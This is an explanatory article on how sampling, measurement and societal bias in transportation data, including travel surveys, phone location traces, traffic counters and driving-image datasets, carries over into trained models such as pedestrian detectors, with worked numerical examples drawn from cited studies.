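# Sampling, measurement and societal bias in transportation data, and how learned models reproduce it

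## Three ways transport data can be biased

Transportation data record how people and vehicles move and what happens to them on the way, including trips, speeds, counts, fares and crashes. Agencies and companies train models on these data to forecast trips, rank dangerous streets, set fares and detect pedestrians. The data can bias a model in three ways. They may leave out some people and places, they may record something other than the quantity that matters, or they may accurately describe an unequal world whose inequalities the model then reproduces.

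Sampling bias can escape notice even in widely used data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US health officials, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, relied on visit counts from SafeGraph, a company that compiled locations from about 47 million phones. The counts had passed simple checks. SafeGraph's own comparison with the census found them "well-sampled across demographic categories", and the counts at North Carolina polling places rose sharply on election day in 2018, as expected. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared the election-day counts at 558 polling places with voter files, which record where people voted and their age and race. An agency handing out masks in proportion to the phone counts would have given the places with the oldest and least white voters 37 per cent less than their turnout warranted, and those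 with the youngest and whitest voters 33 per cent more. The counts were also noisy (their rank correlation with actual turnout was only 0.383), but noise alone would not produce errors that vary with age and race.

### The records and the models

Most of the data comes from six kinds of record. Travel surveys, such as the US National Household Travel Survey, ask a sample of people to report their trips. Phone location traces are series of positions that apps or mobile networks log. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) found in ten US cities that data points can be more unequally distributed among users than wealth. Road sensors, which include wire loops under the asphalt, rubber tubes, radar and cameras, count vehicles and measure their speed at a fixed spot. Police crash records cover only the crashes that officers wrote up. Operators'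 trip records come from fare cards, toll tags and rental apps. London's Oyster card alone logged around 8 million trips a day, according to *Quantifying Equity and Equity Biases in Transportation and Data* (Ricord, 2023). Street images show pavements, crossings and the people on them, but *Sources and Mitigation of Bias in Big Data for Transportation Safety* (Griffin, Mulhall and Simek, 2018) noted that Google Street View pictures carried no time of day, which limits their use for counting pedestrians.

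Training a model on such records means adjusting the numbers inside a formula until its outputs come close to the recorded values. For example, a developer enters the hour, the weather and the neighbourhood, compares the predicted number of bus boardings with the recorded number, adjusts the formula to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. She then scores the model on records she held back. These usually come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same gaps and distortions, and she cannot detect them from the score. Coston and colleagues found the shortfall because they had turnout figures from another source.

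### Sampling, measurement and societal bias

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of fairness definitions, divides "biased data" into two kinds. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. Societal bias can remain without that mismatch, because data that are "representative and accurate" can still record objectionable social structures. Statistical bias can come from who is in the sample or from what the sample records about them, which makes three kinds: sampling, measurement and societal bias.

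- Sampling bias: some people, places or times are more likely to enter a dataset than others, so it does not represent the population on which someone will use the model.
- Measurement bias: the recorded quantity differs from the quantity of interest by an amount that varies with group or place.
- Societal bias: the data are representative and accurate, but record conditions that past or present injustice produced.

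Let Y be the quantity of interest, R the recorded quantity, G a group or place, and S = 1 for cases that reach the dataset. Training fits the model to R among cases with S = 1, but the user wants Y for all cases. Under sampling bias, P(S = 1) varies with G. Under measurement bias, the average of R − Y varies with G. Under societal bias, R equals Y and P(S = 1) is the same for every G, but Y itself is distributed unequally and unjustly. Whether the inequality is unjust is a moral judgement that statistics cannot settle.

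Sampling bias does not always make a model's predictions wrong. If the chance of entering the data depends only on traits that the model takes as inputs, such as age, its predictions at each age can still be right, and the developer can give more weight to ages that are rare in the data. This fails when the missing people differ in ways the inputs do not cover, or when a group is absent altogether. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a bank that has repayment records only for people it lent to. If the bank has always refused a certain kind of applicant, it can only predict whether they would repay by extrapolating from other borrowers.

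Measurement bias is error that varies with group or place. When streets are ranked by counts, the relevant error is the share of events that a counter misses. If a camera misses a tenth of pedestrians on every street, the totals are too low but the ranking is still correct. If it misses a tenth on a lit street and four tenths on a dark one, it will count 900 of 1,000 walkers on the lit street and 720 of 1,200 on the dark one, so the dark street will rank lower even though it is busier.

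Measurement bias mostly comes from proxies, which are recorded quantities used in place of ones that are hard to observe. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Data, Tools, and Metrics for Equity* (2025) distinguishes an indicator, the thing one wants to measure, such as access to employment, from a metric, the data used in its place. A proxy is a metric that measures its indicator only indirectly. Social media check-ins, for example, are a proxy for visits, but people check in where they would like others to see them. In one study that Griffin and colleagues describe, New York's Museum of Modern Art had more check-ins than Atlanta's airport, although the airport had almost three times as many visitors. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), such a proxy becomes a source of measurement bias when it depends on a sensitive characteristic such as race.

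The three categories of bias can share causes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that arrests are a poor measure of crime partly because of racist policing, so an unjust institution can produce a statistical error. They add that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect societal bias, including in how the law defines crime. The categories sort data by what is wrong with the records, regardless of who or what is to blame.

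### Rival classifications

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead divides bias into systemic, statistical and human bias. Systemic bias is close to societal bias. Statistical bias includes both sampling and measurement bias, along with faults of the algorithm such as overfitting. Human bias covers errors of judgement, such as an operator's complacency about automated output. The NIST scheme is better for auditing a whole system, including the people in it, but is less suited to examining a dataset because it groups sampling and measurement bias together, and they need different repairs.

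The transport-safety study by Griffin and colleagues for Safe-D, a university centre, drew on 75 publications and interviews with 10 of the 39 experts approached. It uses terms from survey research: coverage, non-response, sampling, selection, social desirability and aggregation. A follow-up, *Mitigating Bias in Big Data for Transportation* (Griffin, Mulhall and colleagues, 2020), uses four categories: sampling, measurement, demographics and aggregation. The two lists give a good, detailed account of how records go wrong. For instance, social desirability explains why cyclists who share their rides online may log only the long or fast ones. But neither list has a category for a complete and accurate record of an unequal transport system, and ten interviews cannot establish how common each fault is.

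Ricord and Wang (2023), in *Investigation of Equity Biases in Transportation Data*, call a flaw in a data source an "equity bias" when it leaves historically disadvantaged groups under-represented and so leads to a less equitable result. Defining bias by its harm rather than its cause keeps attention on the people affected, but gives less help in choosing a remedy. In his dissertation, Ricord recounts the case of Seoul's Owl Bus, a night service that the city planned from mobile phone data supplemented with taxi records. The method greatly favoured high-income neighbourhoods, and the city overrode it and spread the routes more widely. The problem may have been that poorer residents' phones were missing from the data, that phone and taxi use is a poor measure of who wants a night bus, or that poorer residents travelled less at night because they had no means of doing so. All three might count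 as equity bias, but reweighting, which gives under-represented records more influence so that the dataset matches known population totals, would correct only the first.

The main reason to separate sampling, measurement and societal bias is that each needs a different response. Sampling bias calls for more data or new weights, and measurement bias calls for a better measure or a second source to check against. Mitchell and colleagues warn that societal bias may have no technical solution. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) already applies the same three labels to transport, and its example of a proxy is the use of reported crashes to stand for actual risk.

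*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which divides bias into historical, measurement, representation and omitted-variable bias, observes that different types may have very similar effects on the data. This is also a weakness of the three-way split, because deciding which bias produced a low count takes either information from outside the dataset or an assumption.

### The kind of bias depends on the target

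In a neighbourhood where few people board the bus, fare machines that register every boarding give an accurate count of trips taken, but that count may be a very poor measure of how many people need a bus. Hourly service that stops at eight in the evening discourages some people from riding, and the machines can't record the trips they would have taken. Planners call these missing trips suppressed demand.

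For shared bikes and scooters, *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) formally distinguishes observed demand, which is the number of successful pick-ups, from real demand, which also includes people who found no vehicle. In the simplest case, observed demand is the smaller of real demand and the number of available vehicles. Suppose 40 people in each of two districts want a scooter one morning, and the operator has left 30 scooters in one district and 10 in the other. The records will show 30 trips in the first district and 10 in the second, and a model that fits those records closely will forecast three times as much demand in the first, even though real demand is equal.

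The kind of bias in a dataset depends partly on what the data is used to measure. Low bus ridership figures have no measurement bias for a manager who needs boardings to draw up next week's driver roster, though they may well have societal bias if boardings are low because the city neglected the district for decades. The same figures have measurement bias for a planner who uses them to estimate need when deciding where to add a route. The kind of bias also depends on the unit of analysis. Phones missing from SafeGraph's data are a sampling problem for someone studying people, and a measurement problem for someone comparing visits to places.

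The labels are still not arbitrary. Once someone has specified the target, whether the data misrepresents it is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. But disputes about which bias a dataset has are often about what the model is for.

### Error gaps and equality of opportunity

An error gap is the difference in a model's prediction error between two groups of people or places. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited a model that predicts where phone users in Texas will go next, using data on 4.9 million of them. A prediction counted as correct if any place a user visited in the following week was among the model's top 20 guesses. Accuracy was 39.0% for White users and 33.5% for Black users, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. The data did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from the census make-up of each user's home ZIP-code area. They also assumed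 the model was equally accurate for everyone within an area, so their method could not detect a gap between neighbours. Using counties instead of ZIP-code areas shrinks the gap to 3.2 points, because larger areas average out local differences.

A model with a good overall score can still have such gaps. *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* (2023) reports that earlier models tended to underestimate demand in low-demand areas, and attributes this to the score that developers tuned them for, the mean absolute percentage error. If one person takes a ride, a forecast of three rides is a 200 per cent error, but an underestimate can never be more than 100 per cent off, so tuning for this score favours low forecasts. A company that acted on those forecasts could send too few cars to disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and ridership there would fall further. An error gap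 does not by itself prove that the data are biased, because in this case the fault is in the score and the trip records may be accurate.

Error gaps treat all mistakes alike, and it often matters which way a mistake goes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion for yes-or-no predictions: people who truly have an outcome should be equally likely, whatever their group, to have it predicted. With Ŷ for the prediction and a and b for two groups,

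P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

Equalized odds is stricter and requires the same equality for people with Y = 0 as well. Hardt and colleagues proposed both criteria as alternatives to demographic parity, which requires that the model predict the outcome equally often in each group. They objected that parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group than another, and that a model can satisfy parity even if its predictions are accurate for one group and poor for the other.

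Zheng, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Equality of opportunity in travel behavior prediction with deep neural networks*, applied the criterion to transport. They measure departures from it by the gap between groups' false-negative rates. A group's rate is the share of its members with the outcome whom the model misses. If a model identifies 80 of 100 frequent transit riders in one district and 60 of 100 in another, the rates are 0.2 and 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. They also separate bias already in the data from bias that the modelling adds, since a model can inherit bias from its data and make it worse.

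An important limit of equality of opportunity in transport is that its definition uses Y, but an auditor usually has only R. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts need a bus (Y), but only 80 ride in the well-served district and 40 in the badly served one (R). A model that predicts ridership perfectly identifies every rider, so its false-negative rate against the ridership record is zero in both districts and it satisfies equality of opportunity exactly. Yet it finds 80 per cent of the people who need a bus in the well-served district and only 40 per cent in the other.

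## Who is missing from travel surveys and phone location data

A person has to pass several stages to appear in a travel dataset. The sampling frame, the list or pool that the data come from, has to include them. They need the recording device, they have to respond or consent, the device has to produce enough data, and the analyst has to keep it. In the notation of the previous section, P(S = 1) is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the person passed the earlier ones, so small differences between groups compound. If everyone in a group has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five stages, 59 per cent of the group end up in the dataset. If the chance is 80 per cent, 33 per cent do.

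Travel surveys, phone traces, fare cards and cycling apps can all miss the same person, though at different stages. One example would be a hospital cleaner who works nights, lives in a workers' hostel, has a cheap prepaid phone, pays cash on the bus, and cycles to work when the weather is good.

### The sampling frame

England's National Travel Survey (NTS) draws its sample from the Postcode Address File, a list of all addresses in the country. The survey excludes people of no fixed abode and residents of communal establishments such as care homes, according to the quality report for the Department for Transport's *NTS 2025* (2026). A cleaner who lives in a hostel therefore has no chance of selection, even if she is willing to take part.

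A nearly complete address list can still slightly underrepresent some areas. *An Evaluation of the 2022 National Household Travel Surveys* (Pate, Krile and colleagues, 2024), done independently for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), compared the addresses drawn for the national survey with census figures for their ZIP codes. The sample underrepresented areas with more Black, Hispanic and young residents, more large apartment buildings and more households without a car. The evaluators thought this had a very small effect on the survey's findings, although living in a dense area without a car is closely related to how someone travels.

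Phone traces are drawn from whoever uses the apps or mobile network that supplies the records, not from a list of the population. A cycling app, for example, covers only the people who have installed it. Fare-card data covers only passengers of one transit network who pay by card, so a cleaner who rides the bus without using a card does not appear in it.

### Owning the right device

About 91% of US adults own a smartphone, according to figures cited by den Nijs and colleagues, and ownership is more common among younger, wealthier and college-educated people. Boyd, Dinehart and Williams (2024) point out in *Uses and Limitations of Big Data for Evaluating Transportation Equity* that phone location data may not capture people without a digital device, broadband or a car, although one vendor describes the data as more representative than traditional surveys. Their literature review doesn't measure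 how many people the data leave out.

Where nearly everyone has a phone, who appears in the data still depends on which network people use and how they use it. Ferres and Gauvin (2026), in *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, studied call records from one carrier in Santiago, Chile, in 2016, when the country had about 127 mobile subscriptions per 100 inhabitants. The richest of five groups was the most under-represented, with 31.1 per cent of the population but only 14.4 per cent of the carrier's users. So we can't assume that phone data always over-represent the rich.

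I would not lean heavily on the direction of the Santiago result, though.

The same paper found that districts with more low-income residents had lower coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the richest people being the least covered. This discrepancy may arise partly because the carrier classed its users by salary, while the census benchmark classes households by an index of social and material conditions, so their top groups may not contain the same people.

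### Responding and consenting

Response rates to travel surveys have fallen substantially. The rate for England's National Travel Survey was 54 per cent in 2019. It fell to 16 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic stopped home visits, recovered to only 32 per cent by 2024, and was 28 per cent in 2025. The 2022 US national survey achieved 11.8 per cent, and FHWA's *Moving Forward with the New Era Travel Behavior Data Collection and Processing*, which also covers the 2025 survey, puts the rate at under 10 per cent. *Investigating Travel Survey Representativeness* (Fong and Shaw, 2025) gives 1 to 3 per cent as typical for regional US surveys.

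People who respond to travel surveys differ from those who don't. In the US national survey, respondents were more likely to live in ZIP codes with wealthier residents, fewer Black and Hispanic residents and fewer households without a car. In the Minneapolis–St Paul survey of 2021–22, the agency invited nearly every household in neighbourhoods where at least 80 per cent of residents were Hispanic or non-white. Only 1.6 per cent responded, about half the rate in the urban areas with the lowest shares of such residents. Response also varied by household type. In the two central counties, one-person households in single-family homes made up 6.1 per cent of households but 9.8 per cent of the sample, after Fong and Shaw adjusted for the unequal invitations. Households of three or more in apartments made up 5.0 per cent of households but 2.3 per cent of the sample.

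A low response rate does not prove that the results are biased. Fong and Shaw give the standard formula:

non-response bias = (share who did not respond) × (average among respondents − average among non-respondents)

If respondents and non-respondents travel alike, the bias is zero at any response rate. The 2022 US survey offers a rough test of this, because the contractor ran a second version with members of an existing survey panel. That version's response rate was 1.9 per cent, even though about two in five of the invited panelists took part, so the rate must also count people lost when the panel was recruited. Yet it under-represented poorer households less than the main version did, and the two gave nearly the same travel results. Pate and colleagues judged both fit for purpose. But both versions under-represented poorer households, so they could share an error despite their similar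 results.

Fong and Shaw had a better benchmark for one variable, car ownership, because the Census Bureau's American Community Survey also records it and had an 85 per cent response rate. Among one- and two-person households in single-family homes in the central counties, the travel survey's averages were almost exactly right despite the low response. Among larger households without children in such homes, it found an average of 2.41 cars, compared with 2.94 in the census survey. Within that group, households with fewer cars were more likely to respond, so giving the whole group more weight would not correct the average.

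Phone panels rely on consent, usually a permission the user grants to an app. They have no response rate, because nobody drew up a list of people to invite. The nearest equivalent is coverage, the number of users divided by the census population.

Users of cycling apps choose which rides to record. Someone training for a race has much more reason to record a ride than the cleaner making a ten-minute trip to the hospital. As the previous section noted, cyclists may share only their long or fast rides. An app's map can therefore misrepresent even its own users' cycling by showing their Sunday rides and omitting their commutes.

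### How much data each person produces

Even among the people included in a dataset, some can be represented by far more data than others. In the SRTC's *2022 Household Travel Survey*, which covered the area around Spokane, Washington, 53 per cent of households kept their travel diary on a smartphone, but those households supplied 91 per cent of the recorded trips because the app ran for up to seven days and the online diary for one. An analyst can correct for this by counting trips per day observed. Phone traces are harder to adjust because the amount of data depends on the phone, its apps and its owner's habits.

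Den Nijs and colleagues call this data production bias. They examined the GPS traces of about 2 million smartphone users in the ten largest US cities in April 2019. They measured inequality in data production with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone produces the same amount and approaches 1 if one person produces everything. In New York the index was 0.54, close to the city's 0.55 for income, and a fifth of users produced about 60 per cent of the data. In Philadelphia it was 0.60, against 0.53 for income. The paper's comparison with wealth, mentioned in the previous section, is based on these income figures, and income is much less concentrated than wealth.

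Heavy and light producers of data go to different places. The researchers divided New York's users into 20 equal groups by how much data they produced, and mapped each group's trips between census tracts (small areas of a few thousand people). The same tracts tended to be well connected on every map, but the number of trips between particular pairs of tracts was only weakly correlated across groups. The two groups that produced the most data made far fewer trips in Manhattan than the two that produced the least, and many more in Staten Island. A map that pools all the data over-represents the travel of heavy producers, and a model trained on that map will do the same.

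To find out who produces less data, the researchers inferred each user's home tract from where the phone was at night. They then trained a model to predict the data output of each tract's median user from the tract's poverty, race, education, age and sex. These traits explained 52 per cent of the variation between tracts in New York, and from 37 per cent (San Jose) to 65 per cent (San Antonio) in the other cities. High poverty lowered the predicted output in every city, by up to 14.5 per cent in Phoenix but only 4.9 per cent in San Jose. A high share of Black residents lowered it by up to 16.4 per cent in Los Angeles, 13 per cent in New York and 1.4 per cent in San Jose.

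Graduates are more likely to own smartphones, and in nine of the cities, tracts with many graduates produced more data, by up to 24.6 per cent in San Antonio. In New York, unexpectedly, those tracts produced up to 7 per cent less. This may be because many of New York's graduates live in Manhattan and travel by subway, where phones get no GPS signal, but the study did not test this explanation.

Models of the bias also transferred poorly between cities. A model trained on nine cities and tested on the tenth generally did worse than one trained on the tenth city itself, except in Houston and San Jose. Oddly, a model trained on Los Angeles worked better in San Antonio than on unseen tracts in Los Angeles. Den Nijs and colleagues suspect that a universal correction is unfeasible. An adjustment estimated in one city at least needs to be checked again before it is used in another.

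The study describes tracts rather than individuals, so it can't show that poor people produce less data than their richer neighbours. Some of the inequality may also reflect real differences in behaviour, since people who move around more may give their apps more locations to log.

Fare card data is uneven in the same way, because a daily commuter taps far more often than an occasional rider. As with bus boardings, whether this is a bias depends on what someone uses the taps to measure.

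### Cleaning rules

Before analysing traces, researchers usually delete users with too few data points, because a few locations give little information about where someone went. Den Nijs and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than 30 points in the month, which probably makes their Gini figures too low, since it removes the people who produce the least data. They ask whether such rules remove some groups more than others, but do not answer the question. Ferres and Gauvin kept only users who averaged at least one call a day, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias if some classes call less than others. This rule would exclude someone who sends messages instead of calling.

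Other rules can put people in the wrong place. Analysts commonly assume that a phone's owner lives where the phone is overnight. The cleaner works nights at the hospital, so this rule would keep her in the dataset but record the hospital as her home and assign her the income and race of the surrounding neighbourhood.

Surveys also have cleaning rules. The NTS uses a household's travel diaries only if every member has completed both the interview and the diary. If each person had an independent 90 per cent chance of completing both, 90 per cent of people living alone would qualify, but only 66 per cent of four-person households would. In practice the gap should be smaller, because one member may fill in the diary for another. Still, Fong and Shaw list households of four or more among the groups that several North American surveys under-represented.

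Passengers often tap their fare cards only when they board, so analysts infer where they got off from where the same card is next used. If a card is used only once, analysts may have to discard that journey. A replacement card also looks like a new person.

Some rules about which users to include have little effect on the results. In *Planning for isolation*, Renninger (2026) used phone traces to study income segregation in Brasília and tested stricter minimums for the number of stops per user. Measured segregation shifted somewhat, but the ranking of places from least to most segregated stayed broadly the same.

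### Bias depends on the source

Two phone datasets for the same country can leave out different places. In *One country, multiple portraits*, Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026) compared two such datasets with the 2020 census in all 2,478 municipalities of Mexico. Facebook supplied counts of app users who had location sharing turned on, and the company Veraset combined locations from many apps.

Facebook's coverage was between ten and a hundred times higher than that of the multi-app data, and more even, with a Gini index of 0.12 compared with 0.28. It hardly changed with a municipality's size, whereas in the multi-app data a municipality with ten times the population had about 2.2 times the coverage, based on the fitted trend. Coverage in the multi-app data was higher in places with more internet access, higher incomes, more education and more cars. For Facebook, population size and age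 structure mattered more.

The gaps also clustered in space. Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbouring places are unrelated and near 1 when they are alike, was 0.62 for the multi-app data and 0.28 for Facebook. A planner using the multi-app data would therefore find whole regions thinly covered, and could not fill a gap using data from the municipality next door. Clustering also means that a neighbour's coverage helps to predict a municipality's own, and adding it improved the models of bias for both sources. The improvement was larger for Facebook, where local traits left more unexplained.

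The comparison is not exact, because Meta, Facebook's owner, removes counts below 10 users, adds random noise and smooths the figures across neighbouring areas before releasing them. Smoothing could make coverage look more even than it is, but it is unlikely to explain why different traits predict the gaps in each source. Cabrera and colleagues also note that in the United Kingdom digital access varies more with demographics than with income and education, so a correction built there may not suit Mexico. Den Nijs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about American cities.

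Sometimes a bias is modest and its direction is known. In Renninger's data for Brasília, richer census tracts had somewhat more devices per resident, and tracts with more non-white residents had slightly fewer. Renninger argues that the bias towards richer tracts works against the study's main finding, so the city is, if anything, more segregated than the traces suggest. This reasoning is sensible, but it has to be checked separately for each conclusion drawn from the data. A planner who used the same traces to estimate demand for buses could underestimate the need in poor districts. Renninger also found that 27.5 per cent of populated tracts had no devices.

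How well researchers can check phone location data against the census depends on what the vendor releases. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) used two commercial sources but could compare only one, Cuebiq, with the census. The other, Placer.ai, does not release records for individual devices. Placer.ai says it corrects its panel for age, geography and type of phone, but its method is proprietary, so the researchers could not verify the correction.

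### Why a very large sample does not remove the problem

Phone datasets are much larger than surveys, but their size does not make up for the people they miss, because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error.

Suppose a city has 300,000 poorer residents, of whom 60 per cent ride the bus in a given week, and 700,000 richer residents, of whom 20 per cent do. The true share of bus riders is 32 per cent. A phone panel includes 10 per cent of the poorer residents and 30 per cent of the richer ones, 240,000 people in all. Of these, 18,000 poorer and 42,000 richer people ride the bus, so the panel's estimate is 25 per cent. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 0.2 percentage points, but the estimate is 7 points too low. A random survey of 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points and would usually come closer.

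Doubling the panel does not reduce the bias if its income mix stays the same. A panel with 20 per cent of the poorer residents and 60 per cent of the richer ones has 480,000 people but still puts the share of bus riders at 25 per cent. In the non-response formula, the share of people missing falls from 76 to 52 per cent, but the share of bus riders among them rises from 34 to 38 per cent, and the two changes cancel out. Reweighting by income would correct the estimate in this example, provided that the poorer people in the panel ride the bus as often as those outside it.

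Even very large phone panels can match the population only loosely. *Beyond Distance* (2025) used 25.4 million devices in 11 US metropolitan areas, and the correlation between device density and census population was 0.64. For Cuebiq's panel in Boston and New York, it was 0.75. This correlation is a common but weak check. A panel that included 10 per cent of residents in every rich area and 5 per cent in every poor one could still show a high correlation if the areas' populations varied widely. The correlation can also be low for reasons other than bias. In Brasília it was 0.289, partly because Brazilian census tracts are drawn to have similar populations. Comparing coverage across income and racial groups is more informative.

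A larger sample does not correct errors in what people report. The main findings of the Department for Transport's *NTS 2025* (2026) draw on 20,190 people, 19 per cent more than the year before, but recorded trips per person fell by 9 per cent. Road traffic and other statistics showed no such drop. The survey had just moved most of its travel diaries from paper to a digital form. Perera, Crowley and Cornick (2026), in *National Travel Survey 2025*, attributed about a third of the fall among adults to more people filling in the diary for others in their household, which tends to leave trips out. They found no sign that people reported fewer trips on the digital diary itself, and 65 per cent of the fall remained unexplained.

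## Uneven coverage by road sensors and vehicle cameras

A traffic counter records whoever passes it, whether or not they own a phone or answer surveys, but it covers only one spot. The hospital cleaner appears in its data only if an engineer put a counter on a road she uses, and a research car films her only if it drives down her street while she is out. In the first section's notation, P(S = 1) depends on location and time. A group is under-represented when a larger share of its travel happens where there are no sensors. Reweighting people by age or income cannot correct this because most road sensors record neither, so an analyst has to add sensor locations or reweight the existing ones.

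### Traffic counters and connected vehicles

Highway agencies put most permanent traffic counters on motorways and main roads, which carry most of the traffic. The US Federal Highway Administration bases its monthly national traffic estimates on about 5,000 counters. The country has roughly four million miles of public road, or about 800 miles per counter.

On other roads, agencies usually count for a day or two and adjust the result using seasonal patterns from the permanent counters. Suppose a rubber tube outside a school counts 1,000 vehicles a day in July, and the permanent counters on nearby main roads show 10 per cent more traffic in July than in an average month. The agency divides by 1.1 and estimates a yearly average of 909 vehicles a day. But the school is closed in July, and the true average is 1,400. The tube counted correctly, but the agency applied the main roads' seasonal pattern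 to a side street.

Connected-vehicle data come from cars that send their position and speed to the manufacturer or a fleet operator. Older cars usually lack the equipment, so coverage depends partly on what the drivers on a street can afford. This can make the busier of two streets appear quieter. A street with 2,000 passing cars, 6 per cent of them connected, produces 120 recorded passes, while a street with 3,000 cars, 2 per cent of them connected, produces only 60. The same skew affects the records of harsh braking that some companies sell as a sign of danger. A fixed counter on each street would make it possible to calculate the share of connected cars, but side streets seldom have one.

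### Where the driving images come from

Researchers train and test pedestrian detectors on street scenes filmed from cars. One such dataset, nuScenes, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). That is about five and a half hours of driving. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) describes BDD100K as containing 100,000 images from New York, Berkeley, San Francisco and the Bay Area near San Jose. EuroCity Persons is broader, covering 31 cities in 12 European countries. None of the three includes a street in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so a detector's good score on held-back images from Boston is weak evidence that it would work well in Lagos.

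Benchmark scoring can also hide gaps. *nuScenes* (2019) labels 23 classes of object, but its detection benchmark scores only ten. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* that the benchmark ignores strollers and merges children, police officers and construction workers with adults into a single "pedestrian" class. Adults make up most of that class, so a detector can score well on it while missing many children.

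### From images to missed pedestrians

Annotators draw a box around each pedestrian in these images, and a developer trains a detector to reproduce the boxes. On new images, the detector produces boxes with confidence scores between 0 and 1, and the developer discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. A pedestrian usually counts as found if a remaining box has an "intersection over union" of at least 0.5 with the annotators' box, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together.

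A group's miss rate is its false-negative rate among labelled pedestrians, so a difference in miss rates is a departure from equality of opportunity.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) found that detectors did clearly worse on children. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 images from BDD100K, EuroCity Persons (split into day and night) and CityPersons, another set of European street scenes. Two annotators labelled the age and sex of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed.

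The eight detectors missed an average of 46.6 per cent of the 591 children and 26.9 per cent of the 19,524 adults, and each missed children significantly more often. The gap was still about 20 percentage points in the final version. There, Cascade R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors in the test, missed about 5 per cent of adults and 27 per cent of children, while PRNet, one of the least accurate, missed 44 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of children. Cascade R-CNN's gap was slightly larger than PRNet's in percentage points and far larger in proportion.

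Miss rates in daylight were similar for men and women, at 20.2 and 20.0 per cent in the first version. At night they were 36.6 per cent for men and 40.1 per cent for women. All eight detectors missed a higher share of women than men at night, and six of the differences were statistically significant.

The paper's first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and put this finding in its title, but the final version did not support it. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the original gap. Each missed exactly 38.78 per cent of dark-skinned people, which looks more like a shared processing fault than two separate weaknesses. In the final version, YOLOX missed between 2 and 5 per cent of them, depending on image contrast. The average gap across the eight detectors was below one point at every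 contrast level, and at two of the three levels the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often. In dry weather, two of the eight detectors still showed a statistically significant difference by skin tone, but the average gap was only 0.4 points.

The earlier study by Wilson and colleagues does not independently support the original claim, because Li and colleagues reused its 3,513 skin-tone labels. Its main comparison used 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people in BDD100K's validation images. It measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. When a box had to reach an overlap of 0.75 to count, the average over eight models was 67.1 per cent for light-skinned people and 55.9 per cent for dark-skinned people. At the usual 0.5, it was 92.0 and 91.4 per cent. So the models detected both groups about equally well but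 placed their boxes less exactly around dark-skinned people. The researchers calculated that the figure for 100 people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. All eight models showed a gap in the same direction, but they were all tested on the same 100 dark-skinned people.

A newer test is much larger but does not compare demographic groups. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from the EuroCity Persons dataset, grouped by posture. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people with straight, parallel legs 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking posture. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and a side view often means that someone is crossing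 in front of the car. When an object or another person hid a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average.

These rates depend heavily on the threshold. ALFNet, one of the eight, missed 7 per cent of pedestrians with no threshold and 61 per cent at 0.75. Neither this study nor Li's counted false alarms by group, so a detector that drew boxes almost everywhere would appear to perform very well because its miss rate would be low.

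### Why detectors miss some people more often

If a group is simply rare in the training images, adding more pictures of it should help, and the evidence for this is strongest for very rare classes. Ma and colleagues retrained CenterPoint, an established detector that uses lidar (laser range-finding), on all the nuScenes classes, and it scored only 0.1 out of 100 on children. Labelling a child as an adult counts as an error in that score, so the detector may still have detected the children. CCF, a 2026 detector that combines cameras and lidar, averaged 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. Pasting copies of rare objects into other scenes had helped with moderately rare classes such as bicycles, but not much with strollers. Ma and colleagues did better by training a camera detector separately on large image collections that contain more of the rare classes, then merging its output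 with that of a lidar detector. This method averaged 57.0 over all classes, compared with 47.1 for CCF.

Rarity does not explain every gap in detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with a bent elbow, even though straight elbows were three times as common. Extra data can also narrow one gap while widening another. When they trained a general-purpose detector further on pedestrian images, the penalty for parallel legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75, but the penalty for a side view compared with a back view rose from 7.7 to 11.5.

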